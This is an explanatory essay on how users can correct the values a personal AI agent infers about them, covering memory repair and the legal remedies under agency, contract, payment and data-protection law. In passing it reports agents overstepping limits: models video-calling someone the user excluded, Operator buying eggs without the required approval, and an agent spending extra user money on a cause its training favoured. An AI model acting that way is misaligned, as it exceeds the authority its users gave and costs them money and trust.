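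Storing an edit doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. On average, users got a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. When Guo and colleagues switched off the components that search for matching videos, reserve places for them and raise their ranking in a randomised experiment, same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removed interests can also come back through similar content. Demoting such content reduced same-day reappearances by 11.8% compared with the standard filter alone.

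An interest is easier to act on than a value. The system can act on an interest in "Painting" by finding videos of painting, whereas an agent has to weigh concern for workers against price in every purchase. Even after precedence settles which record the agent should rely on, the agent still has to work out how to apply that record when buying a coat.

### Where the correction applies

Agents often keep an instruction but lose its limits. One user in Chen and colleagues' benchmark agreed to video "for calls with Leah only". Three of the four models then set up a video call with the user's editor as well, and one of them mentioned the restriction while breaking it. When users accepted an arrangement within limits and the agent stored it, OpenJarvis kept the limits in only 4 to 11% of cases, while Hermes Agent kept them in 59 to 73%.

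PASB also found that a saved claim can affect answers about other subjects. When later questions concerned a different area of life from the claim, the agent's answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs if the agent had saved it and 17.8% if it hadn't. The shopper's agent might start lecturing her about labour conditions when she asks for a recipe.

An agent could enforce limits more reliably if they were built into the structure of the user's profile instead of only being described in prose. In *User as Code* (Li, 2026), the profile is a small program that stores facts as labelled data and rules as functions. One rule checks every international trip and raises an alert if the user's passport expires within 180 days of departure. The rule runs whenever the data changes, so it doesn't depend on a request or on the model's memory. In Li's tests, the system raised the right alerts in all 40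 standard scenarios and in 85% of 20 harder ones.

For the shopper, a rule could check the maker's labour record for anything in the category "clothes" and never for printer paper. But a language model has to write the rule, and someone has to decide what counts as an acceptable record. If the model picks a threshold that she wouldn't endorse, the program will apply it every time, so she should see the rule in plain language before it takes effect.

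### Tracing what the old note touched

Agents can see their old notes when they write new ones, so an error can spread through the memory before anyone corrects it. In a test reported by *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The software can turn a remark into a stored fact, and that fact into a line in a summary, without recording the connection, so deleting the original leaves the copies. The paper also reports that one version of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

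From "puts low price first", the agent may already have inferred that the shopper "prefers basic clothing brands" and is "not interested in ethical labels". Correcting the first line would leave the other two active. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a claim can stay in a profile after the conversation that supported it is gone, and describes how reliably any system updates everything that depends on a changed claim as an open question. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, most systems that forget anything do so by letting unused notes fade. A faded note can still come back if a request matches it.

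*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording which messages derive from which, so that deleting one can also delete everything derived from it. That suits a user who wants to erase something, but it could be too drastic for a correction, because a summary of the shopper's year may contain her size and address as well as the mistake about price. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) is closer to what she needs. It treats summaries, stored answers and learned skills as stale once their source changes, withdraws them, and restores repaired versions only together with the items they depend on.

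A provider could test whether such a repair worked by asking about something that depends on the corrected item. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, does this and requires the agent to give only the new value. The agent fails if it gives both the old and new values or says that the value "will change". It also fails if it reveals deleted information, even while explaining that the user deleted it.

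Combining these ideas, the shopper's corrected profile might contain two linked entries:

| | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Low price comes first | Treatment of workers comes first |
| Applies to | All shopping | Clothes |
| Source | Agent's inference from last year's receipts | User's own statement in October |
| Status | Rejected by user | Confirmed by user |
| True during | Never | Always |
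| Notes based on it | Two, withdrawn | None yet |
| Purchases based on it | 45 | None yet |

The old entry is worth keeping because it shows the preference the agent was acting on when it bought Shirt A, which anyone reviewing the purchase will need to know. Li's system never overwrites a fact. It adds each new one to a dated log and periodically rebuilds the current profile from the log. This also deals with contradictions, which can go unresolved in an ordinary collection of notes. A user may still want the old entry erased for privacy, but that also erases the record of the mistake. The survey of graph-based memory describes a system called Kumiho that compromises by keeping old versions for auditing but leaving them out of normal searches.

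An outdated note casts doubt only on purchases made after it stopped being true, so the agent needs dates to tell which past actions a correction affects. Li mentions memory systems that record both when a fact was true and when the system learned it.

Here the old entry was never true, so all 45 purchases need checking, but not all of them will have been wrong. The agent could make each choice again with the corrected entry and see which ones change. The choice of printer paper wouldn't, and neither would the choice of a shirt that was both the cheapest and the most ethically made. If 8 of the 45 changed, she would have a list of those 8 to review. Habermolt's users, by contrast, have to find every affected opinion themselves. But the agent can produce this list only if, at the time of each purchase, it recorded which notes it used and what else was on offer.

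### Errors with no note behind them

Some errors remain even after the agent's notes are perfectly corrected. PASB's agents sometimes relied on the claim even when they had saved nothing. The new chat didn't contain the claim, so these answers must have come from the model's own tendencies and how the questions were phrased. Deleting a note can't remove such errors, just as it can't remove the defaults of Fell's energy agents.

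Models also respond differently to identical notes. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave four models a list of the assistant's proposals, then added whether the user had accepted each one. This raised Qwen's share of correct pairs from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 41%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek got 43% right with the same kind of list, and 73% with its reasoning mode also turned on. If a clear and accurate note has no effect, switching models or turning on reasoning may therefore help the user more than rewording the note again.

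Today's agents store their notes separately from the model, so users can at least correct the notes. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents should periodically train the lessons of their long-term memory into the core model. They want the model to gain general skills rather than memorise individual facts, and occasional training could make agents faster and more capable. But if an agent trained on a year of the shopper's purchases before she corrected it, a preference for cheap goods could become part of the model. She could then delete every note about price and still get Shirt A. A provider that trained agents this way would need to leave inferred values out of the training, or keep an earlier copy of the model to restore when a user rejects an inferred value.

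## What can be undone once the agent has acted?

The shopper now has a corrected profile and a list of eight purchases that her agent would have made differently, but the shirts are still in her wardrobe. Her options depend mostly on what other people have done since the agent acted, such as posting a parcel or believing a review.

### From drafts to medical decisions

| Act | Possible remedy | Who usually bears the cost |
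|---|---|---|
| Unsent draft | Rewrite or delete it | The user, in a minute of her time |
| Order the shop hasn't sent | Cancel it | The shop, which loses a sale |
| Binding contract | Return the goods, negotiate a release or resell | The user, in postage or a lower resale price |
| Message someone has read | Send a correction to the same people | The user, and anyone who relied on the message |
| Counted vote | A corrected ballot or a new vote, if the rules allow one | The user and the other voters |
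| Medical decision | Change the treatment, if there is still time | The patient and the family |

The actions in the later rows are harder to undo, partly because they involve more people. Suppose the agent accepted weekend work in the shopper's name, and her employer then promised a colleague the Saturday off. She can explain the mistake, but someone still has to work on Saturday. If her housing cooperative has already signed a contract with the cheaper cleaning firm, a new vote could leave all 100 members paying to cancel it.

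The agent's provider isn't listed in the last column, although its software made the error. It pays only if its terms promise compensation or a law or court requires it. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the European regulation think tank CERRE, finds that existing rules give little guidance on how consumers, agent providers and traders should share the loss from a wrong purchase.

### When is the user bound?

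Agency law has long governed people who act through others. A principal is someone who lets an agent act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent can commit her to contracts with third parties.

Under agency law, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned price, but the assistant probably has implied authority to spend the $150 because the job is urgent and the choice is reasonable.

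Under the same test, the purchase of Shirt A would probably bind the shopper. She asked for a shirt, and a year of her receipts made it reasonable for the agent to think she wanted a cheap one. The agent was wrong about her values but stayed within its authority. If she had told it never to buy from that maker, it would have had no actual authority to buy the shirt.

She might still be bound by apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led the third party to believe. If the shop has filled 40 orders from her agent and she has paid for all of them, it can reasonably assume the next order is hers too, since it has no way of knowing what she told the agent last night.

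Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, either in words or by behaving as if it were authorised. If an agent bought a shirt without its user's authority, her wearing it would probably count, provided she knew the important facts. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a customer who has a chance to correct an error and doesn't has arguably adopted the transaction. That is harsh on someone who approved a screen showing the price and size but not who made the shirt.

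Finally, the principal can revoke the agent's authority. This ends its actual authority from then on, but its apparent authority can last until the third party learns of the revocation. So if the shopper dismisses her agent, she should also tell the shops it dealt with.

These rules protect third parties as well as principals. As Desai and Riedl point out, if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent. Refunding every purchase that conflicted with a buyer's values would create that problem, since the seller can't check what those values are.

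### Do these rules work for software?

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems to prevent, without proposing to treat software as a legal agent. They argue that engineers can often prevent these problems more reliably than the law can. A human assistant can ignore a spending limit, but a shop's or bank's system can refuse any payment above it. Engineers can also make software report what it did, and the law already has ways to hold the company behind it responsible. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

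They do find that loyalty is a gap in how companies train agents. In their example, a user asks for a record player for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the more expensive shop has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favours that. The purchase is within budget, but the agent has spent an extra $50 of the user's money on a value the user may not share. The shopper had the opposite problem, since her agent ignored an ethical concern she does have. To decide whether either agent was disloyal, someone would need to know what its user values.

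*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, argues that the comparison with agency law fails on loyalty. A human agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal, but several parties control an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions, and the user then makes a request. An agent loyal only to its user would have to help her commit fraud if she asked. Liability can't deter software either, and the providers it might deter can use their terms of service to limit their liability. They can also ask users to approve actions afterwards, which makes a bad outcome look like the user's decision.

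The paper concludes that the provider would have to be the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. But when something goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell which company in the chain caused it, and a provider worried about lawsuits has a reason to discard the logs that would show this.

Divided control is a strong objection to relying on agency law to make agents loyal, but a much weaker one to the rules that bind the user, because a shop that receives an order doesn't need to know who trained the model. If courts borrowed agency law without changing it, users might therefore get its burdens without its protections. The shopper would have to pay for Shirt A, while her claim against the provider could fail because of a clause in its terms. Personal agents would need rules like those for some human agents, such as talent agents in California, on whom the law imposes duties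 that a contract can't remove.

### Errors in automated contracts

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The intent to contract comes from how people programmed and used the machines.

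Part of Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, she might type 1,000 instead of 10 on a shop's automated order page that has no confirmation step. She has to notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right by contract.

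Some lawyers read this more broadly. Stanford Law School and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* both describe section 10 as letting people reverse transactions that an AI agent made for them, if they had no chance to correct the error. The wording doesn't support that reading when the error is by the person's own agent. West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, one state's enacted version of the section, refers to an error "made by the individual". The drafters confirm in their official comment that they meant human error, and that a mistake by the electronic agent is a system error covered by other rules.

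This part of section 10 doesn't cover the shopper's case, because she typed nothing wrong and the error was her agent's conclusion from her receipts. A user who mistyped an instruction to her own agent might argue that it applies to her, since she was dealing with the provider's electronic agent.

Another part of section 10 covers both human and machine errors, but only if both sides have agreed on a security procedure. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a consumer and a shop could agree on a spending limit for her agent. If the shop then failed to check the limit and accepted a larger order, she would have grounds to cancel it. A spending limit wouldn't have helped with Shirt A, which was the cheaper of the two.

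Most other cases fall under the ordinary law of mistake. One ground for escaping a contract is that the other side had reason to know about the mistake. A shop should suspect a mistake if a private customer orders 1,000 shirts, but an order for one cheap shirt looks normal. Mistakes about values are especially hard to undo because the seller usually can't see them.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting leads to the same result. The United Nations' trade-law body adopted it in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The European Law Institute drafts proposals for European law, and its principles on digital assistants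 also attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer. Under these principles, consumers should keep their usual legal protections and suppliers should disclose conflicts of interest.

Those usual protections may help the shopper more than any rule about errors. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they usually pay for the return. She wouldn't have to prove what she values or how the agent got it wrong.

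The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would add rules for AI agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), written for merchants by a company that helps them fight card disputes, describes the relevant article. Users would choose whether the agent asks before every contract, some contracts or none. Whatever they chose, an agent whose provider was paid to propose a contract would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. This requirement would reveal a hidden commission on cheap shirts, but it wouldn't apply if the agent had merely misread someone's receipts. The proposal isn't law, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and Council haven't yet taken positions on it.

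### Disputing the payment

If the shop refuses a refund, the shopper might ask her bank to reverse the card payment. Card networks allow this for specific reasons, such as fraud or goods that don't match their description, but not because the purchase conflicts with the buyer's values.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for agent payments in April 2026. Chargeflow reports that the October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action by the company whose agent pays for her, and adds no new way to dispute a purchase. Mastercard's published principles require clear user intent and an agent that others can verify, but don't cover liability or disputes. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* found no dispute category for agents in either network's current guides.

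So if the shopper authorised her agent to buy shirts and the shop sent the one it ordered, she almost certainly can't get her money back this way. She could dispute the payment if the shop had falsely advertised the shirt as made by fairly paid workers, but her complaint would then be about the shop rather than her agent.

She would have a better argument if she had given the agent an explicit instruction. Visa requires agents to use only criteria that the cardholder has set. If she had ruled out a maker and the agent bought from it anyway, the agent's provider would have broken that rule, and Visa could disqualify it. But the breach wouldn't get her a refund. Visa describes its rules as governing the financial institutions in its system, so to get her money back she would need to rely on her contract with the bank or on the law.

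American law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Under the official guidance for debit cards, someone who lends her card to a relative is liable for everything the relative spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. Regulators haven't said whether an AI agent counts as a person given permission to use a card. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the debit-card rules as written would leave consumers unable to dispute an agent's mistake, and wants regulators to change them. Britain's Treasury has also asked whether its payment rules need changing, but had published no response by mid-November 2026.

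### When the user can't object in time

Most of these remedies have deadlines, and people may find a mistake in their profile long after it began to affect purchases. If the shopper's eight purchases were spread evenly over a year, a shop with a 30-day return window would probably take back at most one. Visa requires agent providers to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days, which would cover two or three of the eight purchases.

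She can at least object late, but someone who is unconscious can't object at all, and doctors may need a decision within minutes. In advance care planning, people record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide, and often choose a relative to speak for them.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could take on that role. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained an agent running on GPT-4o. They told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want CPR if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after they had decided.

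Participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations (87%). But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the agent matched their original decisions only 56 times (75%). Based on the published table of choices, giving the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of those decisions. The most common answers were known only in hindsight, but the comparison suggests that knowing each person added little to the agent's score.

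In 13 of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended CPR for someone who had refused it. In the other six, it recommended against CPR for someone who wanted it, and following that advice would probably have led to the person's death.

The nine changes of mind may have been improvements. One participant said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. But as with Fell's energy agents, people read a fluent argument and moved towards it, and another participant complained the agent was too agreeable. An unconscious patient can't reconsider, so the better test of whether the agent can speak for someone is the decision that person made before hearing its reasons.

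Human proxies also misrepresent patients' wishes, in about a third of cases according to earlier research cited by Sim and colleagues. This doesn't show that the agent is better, because those studies used different patients and questions. But relatives deciding at a bedside also face fear and grief. One participant's mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the opposite.

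Participants disagreed about how much power the agent should have. One would trust it over doctors and over her relatives, who might want to keep her alive no matter what. Others wanted a human witness or a person to approve the final decision. An agent that considered only a participant's own comfort would have misjudged one widow, who chose CPR in most scenarios. She knew it seldom works, but she wanted her children to know that they had tried.

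Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference during a single workshop, so a profile recorded years earlier may be a poor guide. One participant said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. If an agent ever takes part in such decisions, it should show doctors the patient's own words, with the date, beside its conclusion, and a person should make the decision.

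### Designing for mistakes

An agent can usually wait for the user's answer before making a purchase. Desai and Riedl recommend that agents explain any irreversible action before taking it, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. The agent might tell the shopper, "I'm about to buy Shirt A because you usually choose the cheapest. Its maker has a poor labour record." A delay without this information wouldn't help the shopper catch the mistake.

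An agent's own judgement shouldn't determine when it pauses for approval. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used websites for people, was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. But Desai and Riedl describe how it bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. He found out from a card alert. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, asks users to approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. This is safer only if people keep reading what they approve.

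Limits reduce how often an agent has to ask. A spending limit is simple, and a bank can enforce it whatever the agent believes. But if the shopper's agent has to ask only about purchases over $50, it will keep buying the cheap shirts she objects to. She needs a limit by topic, such as "ask me about all clothes", until the agent has shown that it understands her. Visa also requires payment instructions to have an expiry date. A value profile could have one too, and when it passed, the agent would check whether old entries were still right.

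She has a list of eight purchases only because the agent logged the notes behind each one. TinyFish points out that the records Visa requires preserve what the agent processed but not the reasoning behind it. The agent's log should also give the date by which she can cancel or return each purchase, so the list can start with the nearest deadline. She should have her own copy of the log, since a provider facing a claim may not want to keep one.

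Third parties also need to know when the agent needs her approval. If the shop knows that her agent can't buy clothes without it, the shop can't reasonably assume that an unapproved order is valid. If an email is marked "drafted by an AI agent, not yet confirmed", her employer knows not to change the rota yet. Labelling every message would make the agent less useful, because people may wait for her to confirm each one. She could label only messages that make a commitment or state an opinion in her name, and leave the label off simple questions, such as what time a shop closes.

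## Which legal rights to correct and appeal already exist?

Contract law gives the shopper little help, because it protects a seller who couldn't have known what she values. Data-protection law concerns the agent's record of her, and whoever keeps that record may owe her duties regardless of what the shop knew. Her rights depend on where she lives, and several are about to change.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 given people rights against a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use their personal data. For an agent that runs on a company's servers, the controller is normally the provider.

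### Seeing the inference

Article 15 lets her ask the provider for a copy of her personal data. The provider must answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, but it may not be obvious that this includes a conclusion the agent reached by itself.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the exam and wanted to see his script. An AI agent's note that a shopper "puts low price first" is also an assessment of her, so she can ask to see it.

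A provider might cite an earlier ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), about people who had applied for Dutch residence permits. The Court let them see the facts about themselves in their files but not the officials' legal analysis, which it didn't consider personal data. That is a weak defence here because the agent was analysing her rather than the law.

The access right works in practice, since Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT's memory using records that users had requested under it. But a provider can only copy what exists as data. If the weight of 0.7 on price is just a tendency in how the model behaves, the file she receives won't include it. If she waits for the file before sending back the shirt, her 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase could also run out.

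In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the access right as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, controllers could have refused a request from someone who abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". They might have refused the shopper if she requested her profile to support a refund claim, or the Uber drivers in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The EU's data-protection regulators warned that such uses shouldn't automatically count as abuse (Society for Computers and Law, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*).

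The member states' version is milder. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let a controller refuse an access request for abuse only if it could demonstrate an abusive intention. Repeated requests wouldn't automatically be excessive, which matters to a user who checks her profile every few months. None of this is law yet. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, and Parliament should have its own by February 2027.

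### Is a wrong value "inaccurate"?

Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. The provider could reply that its entry is a prediction and that most people with receipts like hers do put price first.

The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give some support to that reply. In one example, a doctor's surgery's computer places a man in a group that is likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if he never gets it, because it only states a likelihood. By the same reasoning, "80% likely to put price first" could be accurate about a shopper who doesn't, while "puts price first" would be false. A provider could therefore make its profiles harder to challenge by adding percentages.

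She has a better argument under *Nowak*, where the Court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong exam answer is accurate data because it shows what the candidate knew on the day, so he can't use Article 16 to improve it afterwards. The data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts. A value profile is meant to represent what the user values, so an entry that fails to do so is inaccurate for that purpose, however sensible the inference behind it. The same entry might be accurate for an advertiser who only wants to predict what she will click on.

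The Court applied this test again in *Deldits* (2025), which concerned a transgender man whom Hungary's asylum register listed as female. The register's purpose was to identify him, so it had to reflect the gender he lived as. The authorities could ask him for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery. The shopper's obvious evidence is her own statement, but the Court hasn't said how much weight that would have against a year of receipts.

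If the provider still disagrees, she can use another part of Article 16, which lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement, such as "Money was tight that year." Under Article 18, she can also require the provider to stop using a disputed entry, with some exceptions, while it checks whether the entry is accurate. Otherwise, the agent could keep buying cheap shirts until the provider reached a decision.

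Article 19 requires the provider to send a correction to everyone it gave the data to, including any partner company that received her profile, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This doesn't reverse purchases the agent made because of the old entry. She could claim compensation under Article 82 for distress as well as financial loss, but she would have to show that the provider broke the GDPR and that this caused her harm. An honest mistake that the provider corrected promptly may not be a breach.

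If the provider refuses the correction, or the correction has no effect, she can complain for free to her national data-protection authority, and she can also go to court. This gives her the independent review that the main personal agents don't offer, although the authority will decide whether the provider complied with the law, a narrower question than whether the agent understood her.

### Objecting to the profile

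A user may not want the agent to infer her values at all. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to profiling on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right applies only if the controller's legal basis is a task in the public interest or its own "legitimate interests". For many features of a personal agent, the legal basis may instead be the user's consent or her contract with the controller. She can withdraw consent, but if the basis is the contract, she may have to switch the feature off or stop using the agent.

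Article 9 of the GDPR places extra restrictions on using data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveals such things indirectly. A note that a user avoids certain foods for religious reasons would clearly be covered. A note that she "cares how workers are treated" is less clear, since it could reflect a political opinion or just ordinary decency. Where Article 9 applies, a commercial provider will usually need the user's explicit consent.

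### Does buying a shirt count as a decision about her?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still have a human at the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

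The Court interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman in Germany after getting her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A narrower reading would have left a gap in her protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

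A shopping agent draws strongly on its value profile, so creating the profile could be a decision in this sense. But the decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. A purchase arguably has a legal effect, because it obliges the shopper to pay. The regulators' guidelines list cancelling a contract as a legal effect, and making one seems no different. Read literally, though, this would entitle people to human intervention even in routine grocery purchases. A court could avoid that result by holding that Article 22 covers decisions a controller makes about someone, not orders an agent places on that person's instructions. The Court of Justice hasn't settled the point.

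Under the guidelines, a decision without legal effects may still qualify if it seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes her from something. Examples include decisions about credit, jobs, education and health care. A decision about one shirt would fall far short. An email accepting weekend work might qualify because it affects her pay and working hours, and there is a good case that a vote in her housing cooperative qualifies because it uses up a legal right.

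A drafted opinion has no effect until someone sends it. If the user reads and approves it first, the decision is no longer solely automated. Clicking approve without reading might not count, since the guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. An opinion that the agent posts by itself could damage her reputation, but few would do enough damage to meet the test.

The Digital Omnibus would change this article too. The Commission wanted to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's May draft restores the right not to be subject to such decisions, along with human intervention and the chance to contest them. However, according to its notes, a company may automate a decision under the contract exception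 even if a human could have made it, which would make that exception easier for providers to use. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's October position also keeps the current definition of personal data, on which all of her rights here depend.

### What an explanation must contain

People subject to these automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that this right entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a formula or a description of every step doesn't qualify. It might be enough to tell the person how far different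 data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote warn that a company could choose whichever one suits it. The ruling is stronger on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, which applies when a deployer, such as an employer or a bank, bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

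It is unclear how far people can use this right today. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. However, the AI Omnibus, adopted this summer, delayed the rules for classifying the relevant systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the delayed chapter, so it appears to be in force, but until the classification rules apply, a deployer could dispute whether Article 86 covers its system.

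Article 86 wouldn't help with Shirt A because the high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education and essential services, not shopping. The Act also doesn't count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so someone who uses an agent for her own errands may have no deployer to ask. The article would help her more if an employer's software rejected her after reading a profile her agent had supplied.

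### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, so the rights of access, correction and objection are much the same there. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some details, and its main data-protection rules took effect in February 2026. An access request now entitles people to what the controller can find through a reasonable and proportionate search.

The biggest change is that British companies no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent for most automated decisions. They must instead tell people about a significant decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including religious and philosophical beliefs, so an agent that acts on its user's faith faces tighter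 limits than one that acts on her preference for low prices.

Since June 2026, controllers have also had to make it easy to complain, for instance with an online form, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. But a user still has to persuade the provider that its entry is wrong. According to the British regulator's guidance, it is hard to call an opinion inaccurate if the record clearly labels it as an opinion.

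### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so the shopper's rights depend on her state. California's law, the Consumer Privacy Act, is the clearest about inferences. It counts them as personal information when they are used to build a profile of traits such as someone's preferences, attitudes and psychological trends. In 2022, the state's attorney general confirmed that people can ask to see inferences a business generated internally, though the business doesn't have to reveal how its algorithm works. Since 2023, Californians have also been able to request corrections, and a business that agrees to one must take steps to keep the information corrected. That should stop an agent from drawing the same conclusion again from the same receipts. The law covers larger businesses and some that trade heavily in data.

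California's rules on automated decision-making technology are less useful to her because they cover only significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, and only technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give notice, explain the logic behind a decision on request, and usually let people opt out. They can often refuse an opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

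Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, replacing it with a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public services. If automated technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then request a human review and ask how to correct wrong data.

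The bill requires whoever does that review to have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also look at the available primary evidence without deferring to the system. However, the company only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data also excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A company could classify "puts low price first" as any of these, so Colorado's new law leaves out the kind of error the shopper found. The law also excludes product recommendations. Nor does it cover a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms forbid that use.

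The state's older privacy law already lets residents see and correct their data. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so a user whose request fails can't sue under it.

### An agent on the user's own computer

These rights only help if there is a company to exercise them against. Suppose the shopper runs both OpenClaw and its model on her laptop. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, and the volunteers who wrote the software never see her data. She decides what the agent stores and why, so in effect she is her own controller. If editing the file has no effect, she has nobody to send a request to.

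Most people who run an agent themselves still use a company's model over the internet. If the company keeps a shopper's prompts for its own purposes, such as improving the model, it is a controller for that use and owes her the usual rights. If it only processes the prompts on her instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR. Processors must keep data secure, but access and correction are the responsibility of the controller, who here is the shopper herself. In that case, the household exemption, which was meant to spare people paperwork over things like address books, leaves her with no company that must give her access to the data or correct it.

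The Council's May draft would narrow the gap slightly by requiring processors to build data protection into their services. New EU product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will also cover software, except free software supplied outside a business. People will be able to claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for an unwanted shirt.

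### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European law protects the data people provide far better than the conclusions companies draw from it. On their reading, rulings such as *YS* and *Nowak* let people see many inferences but seldom challenge them, because the European Court of Justice leaves the quality of decisions to other areas of law. Employment law, for example, can limit how a company treats job applicants, but no comparable body of law governs how an agent infers what its user cares about.

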